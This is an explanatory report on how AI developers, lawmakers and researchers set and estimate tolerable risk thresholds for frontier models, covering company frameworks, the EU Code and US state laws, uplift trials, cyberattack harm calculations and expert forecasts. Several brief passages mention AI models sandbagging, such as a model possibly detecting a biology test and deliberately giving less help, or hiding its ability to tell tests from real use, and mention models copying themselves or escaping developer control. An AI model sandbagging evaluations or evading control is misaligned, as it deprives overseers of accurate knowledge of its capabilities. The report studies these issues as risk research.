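In December 2025, SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, examined twelve companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported each score with quotations and reasons. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere had the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

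The team also calculated a "peer ceiling", the mark of an imaginary company that matched the best existing score on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Risk tolerance belongs to the last of these areas, which has the lowest ceiling. Every company scored below 25% for defining its tolerance. That includes xAI, which gives figures for refusals and lies but not for the probability and severity of harm. A company with poor governance could improve a great deal by copying its rivals, but it would learn much less from them about how to state a tolerable risk, because none of them does it well.

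Stelling and colleagues give two reasons for companies to state their risk tolerance explicitly. Without an explicit tolerance, a company defines acceptable risk through whatever safeguards it happens to choose, and outsiders cannot examine the choice. An explicit tolerance also makes it obvious when a company lowers its standards. Anyone could see that moving a limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 made it ten times looser, but the same change could pass unnoticed if the company wrote only "acceptable" both times.

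The low marks reflect more than a lack of numbers. Stelling and colleagues object that words such as "severe" come without measurable conditions, "quantitative or qualitative". A regulator can set a usable limit without knowing the probability of death, as HSE does when it restricts a chemical in workplace air. However, the marks depend on the scorers' judgement and cover what companies promise in writing, not what they do, so a company that manages risk well could score badly because it describes its work badly. The assessment also came before the 2026 revisions, though the new documents still contain no tolerable probability of harm.

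### What the law fixes and what it leaves open

Company frameworks now have some legal force. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that they served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for laws in California and New York. Lawmakers have mostly required developers to write frameworks and publish or submit them, but have let them choose the limits.

The AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever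 is higher.

Under the Code, a company must decide in advance how it will judge whether a systemic risk is acceptable, and must justify its criteria. It normally uses risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The company must also leave a safety margin and may not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable. It must define the tiers by the model's capabilities, but estimates of risk are optional, so a company can meet the requirement for measurable criteria without estimating the chance of harm.

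In OpenAI's tiers for biological and chemical weapons, for example, a model reaches the second tier if it gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021, enough for them to create a known threat. It reaches the third if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process by itself when connected to laboratory equipment. Testers can gather evidence about each of these abilities, but to estimate the risk they would also need to know how many people would try to use the model this way, how often the safeguards would fail and how many attempts would succeed.

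California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

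HSE's limit for a major industrial site uses nearly the same number of deaths as SB 53, but also sets a maximum frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. As an illustration, suppose two AI models could each help someone kill 60 people, one with a chance of 1 in 100 a year and the other with a chance of 1 in 1 million. The first would exceed HSE's limit 50 times over, and the second would be 200 times below it. SB 53 gives no figure for likelihood, only the word "material", and does not forbid the release of either model.

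SB 53 requires large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. As Stelling and colleagues note, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

This gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to release only models that answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, while another promises to keep risk "acceptable". If both release a model that answers 1 in 10, the first has clearly broken its promise, but the second can argue that it hasn't. The fine is also small, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification.

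Companies can also keep their legal and voluntary promises in separate documents. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements and uses the *Preparedness Framework* for its own, sometimes stricter, practices. Anthropic likewise addresses SB 53's definition in a separate compliance framework. A company that broke only its voluntary policy might therefore escape a fine.

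New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An earlier version, which the state legislature passed in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". That wording also gave no probability, but it set a limit on risk that courts could have interpreted. Lawmakers dropped it when they brought the act closer to California's law.

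Illinois has gone further on enforcement. Its SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Audits should make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework. However, if the company has promised only to keep risk "acceptable", an auditor will find it difficult to say that the company has broken that promise.

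### Agreements between countries

International agreements have not set common limits on AI risk. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised to have outside testing done "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common risk limits, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

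The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks governments for an international agreement, by the end of 2026, to prohibit certain AI uses and behaviours outright. More than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures backed it when it began in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. The organisers' examples include giving AI command of nuclear weapons and releasing systems that can copy themselves without human control. Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December 2026.

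A red line can avoid the question of probability when it covers something that people directly control. A government can decide not to connect an AI system to its nuclear launch controls, and others could in principle check that it has kept to that decision. A red line is harder to apply to what a model might do after release. No developer can prove that a model will never copy itself without permission, so whoever enforces the rule must decide how small the chance has to be.

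## Can a limit on harm be turned into a test for an AI model?

A developer can test whether a model can break into a simulated computer network, but no test measures how many deaths a model would cause per year. HSE states its limits as a chance of death, while most AI companies state theirs as something a model can do. To connect the two, a developer has to work out how capable a model would have to be for the risk to reach the limit. Koessler and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI companies do this, and in July 2026 another group tried it with figures for cyberattacks.

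### Computing power, capability and risk

Existing and proposed limits for AI models use three kinds of measure. For a car, the equivalents would be engine size, top speed and the yearly chance that the car kills someone. The last column of the table shows how Koessler and colleagues recommend using each measure.

| Type of limit | What it measures | Example | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | The number of calculations used to train the model | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Picking out models that need a closer look |
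| Capability threshold | What the model can do | The model can help a novice make a known biological weapon. | Deciding when a model needs more safeguards |
| Risk threshold | The likelihood and severity of harm | The model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. | Helping to decide where capability thresholds should go |

Developers can forecast training compute before they start training, which makes it a convenient first filter. The EU's AI Act uses the figure in the table to determine which models its rules on systemic risk cover. A US executive order set a threshold ten times higher, but the White House rescinded it in January 2025. Compute is a poor guide to danger, though. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, a developer could match a model at the European threshold two years later with about a ninth of the compute,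 and the new model would fall below the threshold.

Capabilities are closer to harm, but the same capability is more dangerous when more people want to misuse it or when hospitals and power companies have weak defences. A risk threshold accounts for all these factors.

### The arguments over risk thresholds

One advantage of stating limits as risk is that it gives different dangers a common unit. A company that sets separate capability thresholds for hacking and for biology may tolerate far more danger from one than from the other without noticing. If it states both as expected deaths, it can compare them and spend its safety budget where it does the most good. Koessler and colleagues admit that a company could get this benefit from risk estimates alone. A threshold adds a commitment, which matters because a company that has already built a model has strong reasons to decide that whatever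 risk it finds is acceptable. A limit chosen beforehand makes this harder. A risk limit also leaves developers free to find cheaper or better safeguards, whereas a rule that prescribed today's safeguards might soon be out of date.

The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about attackers. A threshold may also encourage companies to produce low estimates. One remedy is to have different assessors estimate separate parts of the risk, such as planning a biological attack and obtaining the materials, so that it is harder to steer the total below the limit.

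Another objection is that AI is like electricity, and nobody holds electricity suppliers responsible for everything people do with it. Koessler and colleagues accept that regulators would have to specify which harms count. They suggest focusing on single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no downstream company is responsible. Setting the limit also requires difficult judgements, such as how much to value a life or future generations, though companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model.

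Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a model. Until risk estimates improve, they want risk thresholds to "inform" these decisions but not determine them. For example, an estimate above the limit might oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. A company could also keep a capability threshold that an estimate suggested was too lax, if it had good reason to distrust the estimate or if the capability brought large benefits. This is sensible while estimates are poor, but it makes the limit easy to avoid unless the company has to explain its reasons to outsiders.

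### From a tolerable harm to a required safeguard

The table shows how a company could get from a limit on harm to a rule about safeguards. All the numbers are invented.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Tolerable harm | A model may add no more than one expected death a year through cyberattacks on hospitals. |
| Risk model | Attackers would use the model in 1,000 attempts a year, and each successful attack would cause 0.05 deaths on average. |
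| Dangerous capability | The model may raise the chance of success by at most 2 percentage points, because 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1. |
| Test score | Experts judge that a model that completes 10% of attacks on a simulated hospital network would raise the real chance of success by 2 points. The capability threshold is therefore 10%. |
| Required safeguard | A new model completes 50%, which the experts equate with a rise of 10 points, or five deaths a year. Safeguards must stop at least 80% of the attempts. |

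Once the company has done this work, its staff only need to run the test and check the safeguards. But the threshold is only as accurate as the risk model used to set it. If attackers made 10,000 attempts a year instead of 1,000, an AI model just under the 10% threshold would cause ten deaths a year instead of one. The company would have to lower the threshold even though the AI model had not changed.

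Limits on harm in other industries vary too widely to settle which number an AI company should start from. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people. The yearly chance that regulators call acceptable ranges from 1 in 1 million, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. A company that started from the Swiss figure would get a far stricter test than if it had started from the British one.

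A limit should also depend on how many scenarios it covers. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers during a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast), but later set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. An AI company that divided cyberattacks into ten scenarios would likewise need a stricter limit for each scenario than for cyberattacks as a whole.

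In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so. This can make a threshold too strict because it ignores anything that might prevent the harm.

### Limits based on uplift

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) proposed limits based mostly on what a model can do or has done, because reliable probabilities for rare catastrophes were not available.

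| Danger | A model crosses the proposed limit if it, for example: |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | is substantially more useful to an attacker than the internet, scientific papers and technical manuals |
| Cyberattacks | helps to create new or highly sophisticated attacks |
| Autonomy | can copy itself, or substantially speeds up AI research |
| Manipulation | makes fraud more effective than existing techniques do |
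| Deception | can substantially and persistently deceive the people who test it |
| Toxic content | produces illegal content on request |
| Discrimination | fails industry standards for bias and causes substantially unequal outcomes |
| Economic disruption | could displace so many workers that large groups fall into poverty |

They call for "good, not perfect" thresholds because the harms are severe enough that society should prevent them instead of learning from them, and because the evidence needed for a perfect threshold may not arrive in time. They set the limits low to allow for mistakes. They also want some limits to apply regardless of a model's safeguards, because users have found ways around nearly all of them, and because a company can withdraw a model from its own servers but cannot recall one that people have downloaded. Crossing a limit may lead to stricter precautions instead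 of stopping the project.

Most of these limits depend on words such as "substantially", which leave as much room for argument as the companies' own frameworks do. For weapons, Raman and colleagues offer something more exact. In an uplift study, one group of volunteers plans a fictional attack with only the internet, while another group also has the model, and experts score both sets of plans. The risk is intolerable if, at any stage of an attack, the model does one of the following:

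- It raises the estimated chance of success by at least 25 percentage points.
- It raises a score for accuracy or completeness by at least 25 points out of 100.
- It takes novices at least halfway to the level of experts, provided that this is a rise of at least 10 points.

Suppose novices score 20 without the model and experts score 60. A model that raises novices to 40 crosses the limit because it closes half the gap with experts, even though the 20-point rise is less than 25 points. If experts scored only 36, a rise to 28 would also close half the gap, but 8 points would be too small a rise to count.

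Small studies can easily miss a real effect. If a trial finds a rise of 15 points with a margin of error of 15 points, the true rise could be anywhere from 0 to 30. Raman and colleagues would treat the overlap between this range and the limit as a reason to repeat the study with more people.

These limits are much easier to apply than a limit on the probability of mass death, but they are not derived from one. A model that raised an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 20% would make success 20 times as likely and still pass the 25-point test. If the attack would kill 100,000 people, each serious attempt would cause 19,000 more expected deaths. Such a model might fail the halfway rule, depending on how well experts do.

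For deception, Raman and colleagues suggest a limit on how often a model can correctly tell whether it is in a test or in real use. Guessing would give 50%, and they set a preliminary limit of 60%. The length of the test matters because a model that only guessed would reach 60% about a quarter of the time on 20 questions, but about 3% of the time on 100. A model could also hide this ability by answering at random.

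### The cyberattack calculation

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to start from harm. They wanted a minimum standard that would apply to every company and that outsiders could check. For cyberattacks, they used the formula

expected harm = number of attacks × chance of success × harm per successful attack

and applied it to ten kinds of attack, from simple phishing to the disruption of critical infrastructure. They chose the inputs so that the harm without AI came to $500 billion a year, a published estimate of the worldwide cost of cybercrime with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

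The chance that a capable attacker would succeed with AI was estimated using a test called The Last Ones, in which a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. No model had completed all 32 steps before April 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

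One kind of attack, ransomware against large companies, shows how the calculation works. Anterola and colleagues assumed 50,000 attempts a year without AI, and 10% more if the public could use a model like Mythos Preview. They took the success rate of the extra attempts from the test and put the harm at $4 million per success:

5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

The same method gave $67.9 billion for all ten kinds together. They then calculated that keeping the added harm under $1 billion a year would require cutting exposure to about 1.5% (1 ÷ 67.9) of its level under public access. The next table gives their estimates for different kinds of release.

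| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $135.8 billion |
| The public, through the company's servers | $67.9 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's staff only | Less than $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues describe the inputs as illustrative. They had no measurements of how well vetting works, for example, and assumed it would cut harm from the least skilled attackers to 0.1% of the public level and harm from the most skilled to 9%. They treat the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check and do not claim that any company meets it.

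The $1 billion limit is also poorly suited to this test. In California's SB 53, it refers to the damage from a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is an annual total. Nearly three-quarters of that total comes from common crimes such as phishing, with an assumed loss of $10,000 per success for the simplest kind, so it is a poor measure of the chance of a catastrophe. An extra $1 billion a year would add only 0.2% to the existing $500 billion of cybercrime. A government might reasonably tolerate that for a very useful model, and a much higher limit could be met with much weaker safeguards.

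The test score has little effect on the result. If a model never completed the test but helped with the other crimes as much as Mythos Preview, the total would still be $49.9 billion, and the permitted exposure would be 2% of public access. If it succeeded every time and the other inputs stayed the same, the total would be about $80 billion and the permitted exposure would be 1.25%. The model's ability to break into a network by itself, which is the ability that most worries governments, would therefore hardly change the safeguards it needed.

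Anterola and colleagues would require stronger safeguards for any model whose rate of full completions is "distinguishable from zero", because the first completions marked a real change in what models could do. The harm calculation explains why that change matters, but the proposed threshold is an ordinary capability threshold and isn't based on the dollar figures. Its advantage over company policies is that it would apply to everyone. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 triggered safeguards under OpenAI's policy, while Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for the more capable Mythos Preview to cross.

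The rule needs tightening, however. To stop one lucky run from deciding the outcome, it counts a model as crossing the threshold only when the lower end of a confidence interval is above zero. But with the statistical method used, a single success is enough to put the lower end above zero. A model with a true success rate of 5% would therefore cross the threshold in about 40% of ten-run tests. More runs would make the result depend much less on luck.

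### How quickly a test goes out of date

By July 2026, completing The Last Ones was no longer unusual. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did it once in ten attempts, and the best American models did it 6 and 7 times, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government testing bodies. Kimi K3 would have crossed the proposed threshold shortly before its planned release for anyone to download, the most dangerous kind of release in the table above.

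Britain's AI Security Institute has since built a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. It adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

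The price of a run matters for the harm calculation. Anterola and colleagues assumed 5,000 extra ransomware attacks on large companies a year, and 5,000 runs at $50 each would cost $250,000. They acknowledge that the number of attacks may come to depend more on what AI can do than on how many criminals there are, which would make their estimate too low.

Other tests are still too hard for the leading models to complete. The security company Irregular sets models challenges on real software and hardware, without planted weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%, but neither solved any in the top "Elite" category. A threshold such as "solves one Elite challenge" would separate today's models from more dangerous ones, whereas a threshold based on The Last Ones no longer separates the leading models from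 each other. A rule that relies on a test therefore needs a procedure for replacing that test. Anterola and colleagues partly meet this need by proposing higher thresholds for finding unknown flaws and for breaking into well-defended targets.

A score also depends on how much computing the tester allows. The proposed rule gives each attempt at The Last Ones 100 million tokens. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that models would probably do better with more. A criminal with enough money can exceed the testers' limit, so a model that narrowly fails the test may succeed in practice.

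### Why biology gave no limit

Anterola and colleagues applied the same formula to biological weapons and found that they could not fill in its values. Criminals attack computer networks every day, so analysts can correct a bad estimate of cybercrime against real data. But there have been effectively no attempts at sophisticated biological attacks, so nobody has observed the success rate of a complete attack, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. Experts can still estimate these values, but they have no outcomes to check their estimates against.

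Existing tests also focus on the wrong stages of an attack. An attacker has to succeed at every stage, from planning to release, so the chances multiply. If planning succeeds half the time and each of three practical stages succeeds one time in ten, the whole attack has a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. A model that made the planning perfect would raise this to 1 in 1,000, but one that doubled the chance at each practical stage would raise it to 1 in 250. Most tests measure knowledge and planning, where models already do very well. No agreed tests measure how much AI helps with the later practical stages, though laboratory automation and AI design tools are making some of these easier.

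Studies of whole attacks come closer to what the formula needs, but their results are unclear. In Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4 raised participants' scores 1.82-fold and Opus 4.5 raised them 1.97-fold, just short of the company's twofold warning level. The later Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so the differences may be due to chance. Opus 4.6 may also have detected that it was being tested and deliberately given less help.

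Anterola and colleagues therefore describe only what a future limit might look like, such as a doubling of the estimated chance of success that comes mainly from the practical stages. The 25-point limit from Raman and colleagues does not need the missing data because it is not derived from a level of harm. It is a reasonable trigger for extra safeguards until better evidence is available. But if a model raises scores by 20 points, staying under the limit does not show that its risk is tolerable.

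### Measuring speed instead of harm

Anterola and colleagues abandoned expected harm as the measure for AI that automates AI research. Faster research might worsen every other danger, by leaving less time to build defences or by producing models that people understand less well, but it has no precedent and no single path to harm. The researchers therefore looked for a rule that the leading companies had already more or less accepted, and proposed that a model should not cause AI progress to run at five times its earlier trend for three months or more.

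This figure can be the same for two company thresholds that look quite different. Anthropic's threshold is a doubled pace of progress, which adds one extra year's worth of progress over a year. OpenAI's is a fivefold pace for "several months". If that means three months, it produces 15 months' worth of progress in three, which is also one extra year's worth.

The measure of progress was an index that combines many tests of AI ability. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview scored 161 about four and a half months later, a rate of 43.6 points a year. That is about 2.7 times the rate for earlier Claude models, which had improved by 16.4 points a year. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross the threshold.

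Outsiders can check this calculation from published scores, which they cannot do for most company thresholds. It does not show why progress sped up, though, and a company might cross the line just by buying more computing power. Anterola and colleagues think extra precautions could be justified even then, since faster progress adds to other risks whatever its cause. A more serious weakness is that by the time a company crossed the line, the extra year of progress would already have happened, and the new model would be available to speed up further progress.

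## How well can the risk from an AI system be estimated?

Anterola and colleagues had to assume most of the figures in their cyberattack calculation, and they could not fill in the formula at all for biological weapons. Better figures could come from records of past incidents, tests of AI models, trials with human volunteers or expert judgement. Analysts can combine these in a causal model, which traces the steps from what an AI system can do to the harm that results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed these methods. It finds no consensus on which methods are state of the art, although the EU's Code of Practice tells companies to use state-of-the-art methods.

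### Incident records and capability tests

Incident records document harm that really happened, but they are much less complete for AI than for floods, where analysts can check a risk model against decades of events. Workshop participants worried that developers highlight good examples and leave out failures, and that incident reports often omit what the AI system did. Lists of software flaws typically do not record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did. As more criminals use AI routinely, analysts will also have fewer attacks without AI for comparison.

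The absence of past incidents is weak evidence of low risk when the harm is rare. If the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic were 5%, there would still be an 86% chance of seeing none in three years.

Capability tests provide evidence before anyone gets hurt. Jackson and colleagues consider them most useful for showing that a model has an ability, and much less useful for estimating how likely people are to use it or how much damage they would do. The workshop participants also noted that tests become too easy as models improve, that some models can detect when they are being tested, and that developers can tune a model to a particular test.

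A model that completes a task in testing can do that task, but a model that fails may also be able to do it. The testers may not have found the right way to ask, and a user with more time or better tools may succeed later. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, therefore describe test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and call it a dangerous mistake to treat them as an upper bound.

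### A trial in a real laboratory

AI can help people with limited training perform at or above expert level on computer-based biology tasks, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Making a virus also takes practical skill, which these tasks do not measure.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the practical side with a randomised trial. In summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught either group the methods or told them which materials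 to choose.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. Pooling the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. The people with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored.

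The trial shows that high scores on a screen can greatly overstate how much a model helps in the lab. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But these results would not settle whether a model had crossed a limit. Anterola and colleagues suggested that a future limit for biological weapons might be a doubling of the chance of success, and the trial's range includes both a doubling and no effect.

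The results also aged quickly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reviews the participants' conversations with the models and finds that the advice was frequently wrong. The mid-2025 models recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for assembling them, while a 2026 model recommended the right ones. If bad advice partly explains why the AI group did no better, repeating the trial with current models could produce a different result. Hong's team published about six months after the last laboratory session, so even a fast trial may describe models that developers have already replaced.

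### What experts predict

The laboratory trial also gave a rare chance to check expert judgement. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Thirty were "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

| Share completing the three core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
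|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Every group expected AI to help much more than it did. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, although that ranking is uncertain because there were only 17 of them. Analysts rely on such judgements for most of the figures that nobody can measure.

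*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 specialists and 22 top forecasters about the risk of an epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute summarised the results in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The median specialist put the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose, at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. These estimates imply at least 300 and 1,500 expected deaths a year, respectively. The 0.3% already includes the effect of whatever AI the specialists expected by 2028, so it is not an estimate of the risk without AI.

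They also thought safeguards would greatly reduce the risk. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the specialists' own figures then implied a risk of 1.5%. Parry and colleagues later asked their 77 forecasters about a similar epidemic in 2028, and the median answer was again 0.3%. The two panels had different members and answered slightly different questions, but a company that had promised to act once the risk passed 1% would have had to act on the 1.5% estimate and not on the 0.3% estimate.

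The median also hides wide disagreement among Parry's forecasters. The middle half gave answers from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. When 65 of them answered again after seeing the trial results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Asked about a future trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, they gave a median estimate of 0.7%. A regulator could use answers like these to decide in advance which trial results should lead to stricter safeguards.

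AI systems may soon make many of these forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which several leading models estimate the chance of various catastrophes. The institute notes that existing forecasts "vary wildly". In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, but treats their skill at conditional questions as an open problem. Whether to release a model is a conditional question, since it depends on how the risk would differ if the company held the model back. The company can only release the model or hold it back, so forecasters see just one of the two outcomes and get little chance to learn from their mistakes. Using AI systems to estimate the danger of AI systems is also somewhat circular,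 as Jackson and colleagues point out.

### Putting the evidence together

A causal model at least shows how an estimate was reached. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses past cases and expert judgement to estimate the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. It assumes that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and helps them plan an attack. The chance then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the 0.85-point rise gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. A reader who thinks an epidemic would kill half as many people can therefore halve the added harm to 6,000 expected deaths a year.

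Jackson and colleagues compare two ways of building such models. The **scenario approach** starts with particular attacks. Analysts use past data to estimate how often people attempt each attack, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage follows. Experts then judge how much an AI system's test score should change these figures. The experts give ranges, so a computer repeatedly draws values from them and adds up the results to produce a range for yearly damage. One team has applied this approach to cyberattacks using two common tests of hacking ability.

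The other approach uses a **Bayesian network**, a diagram of the factors that affect a risk, with arrows from causes to effects. The factors can include defences as well as attacks, and each has a table giving its probability for every combination of its causes. The network is meant to estimate the probability that a threat has crossed a set limit.

A risk estimate can depend heavily on how its factors are connected. Suppose an attack has two difficult steps, and experts see a 30% chance that the next model can do each of them. The chance that it can do both is 9% if the two abilities are independent, but close to 30% if a model that can do one can nearly always do the other. Most current risk models assume independence, though AI abilities tend to improve together. A Bayesian network can represent the connection, but it needs many more figures. A factor with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024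 probabilities, and experts would have to guess most of them. A standard network also cannot represent a loop, such as attackers and defenders changing tactics in response to each other.

The scenario approach is better suited to finding the step where a safeguard would reduce risk the most, and the network is better suited to deciding whether a limit has been crossed, so the two conflict less than they may seem to. People who developed each approach wrote the comparison together and recommend using several risk models and comparing the results.

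The workshop participants disagreed more about how to carry out either approach. Some doubted that detailed models are worthwhile with so little data, since extra steps can make a guess look precise. Participants also disagreed about using AI systems in place of human experts, who are scarce and expensive, and some objected that nobody had shown these systems to be accurate. They did not agree on how often to update a risk model, though most thought new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable AI model, should prompt an update.

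A risk model covers only the scenarios that someone has chosen, which is a more serious problem for anyone setting a limit. Workshop participants thought that many current methods therefore give something like a lower bound. If five scenarios add up to $200 million of damage a year, the total could still exceed a limit of $1 billion, because a sixth might cause more damage than the other five together. Nobody can check the total against past catastrophes either. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model against trials with volunteers, and testing how sensitive the result is to changes in an uncertain figure.

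### The arithmetic of rare failures

A developer could try to avoid all this guesswork by testing the finished system many times and counting its failures. If the system fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

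(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | What they show about the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | Below about 1 in 100 |
| 30,000 | Below about 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | Below about 1 in 1 million |
| 3 billion | Below about 1 in 1 billion |

A limit of 1 in 1 billion per hour, like the one for aircraft, would take 3 billion hours of flawless operation to confirm in this way. With 1,000 copies running day and night, that is about 340 years.

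*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Ricky Butler and George Finelli, 1993) argues that no practical amount of testing can establish the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires. Running several separately written programs side by side does not solve the problem, because nobody can show that they fail independently. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion. Someone who sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing, and knows nothing else about it, should give it only about an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing.

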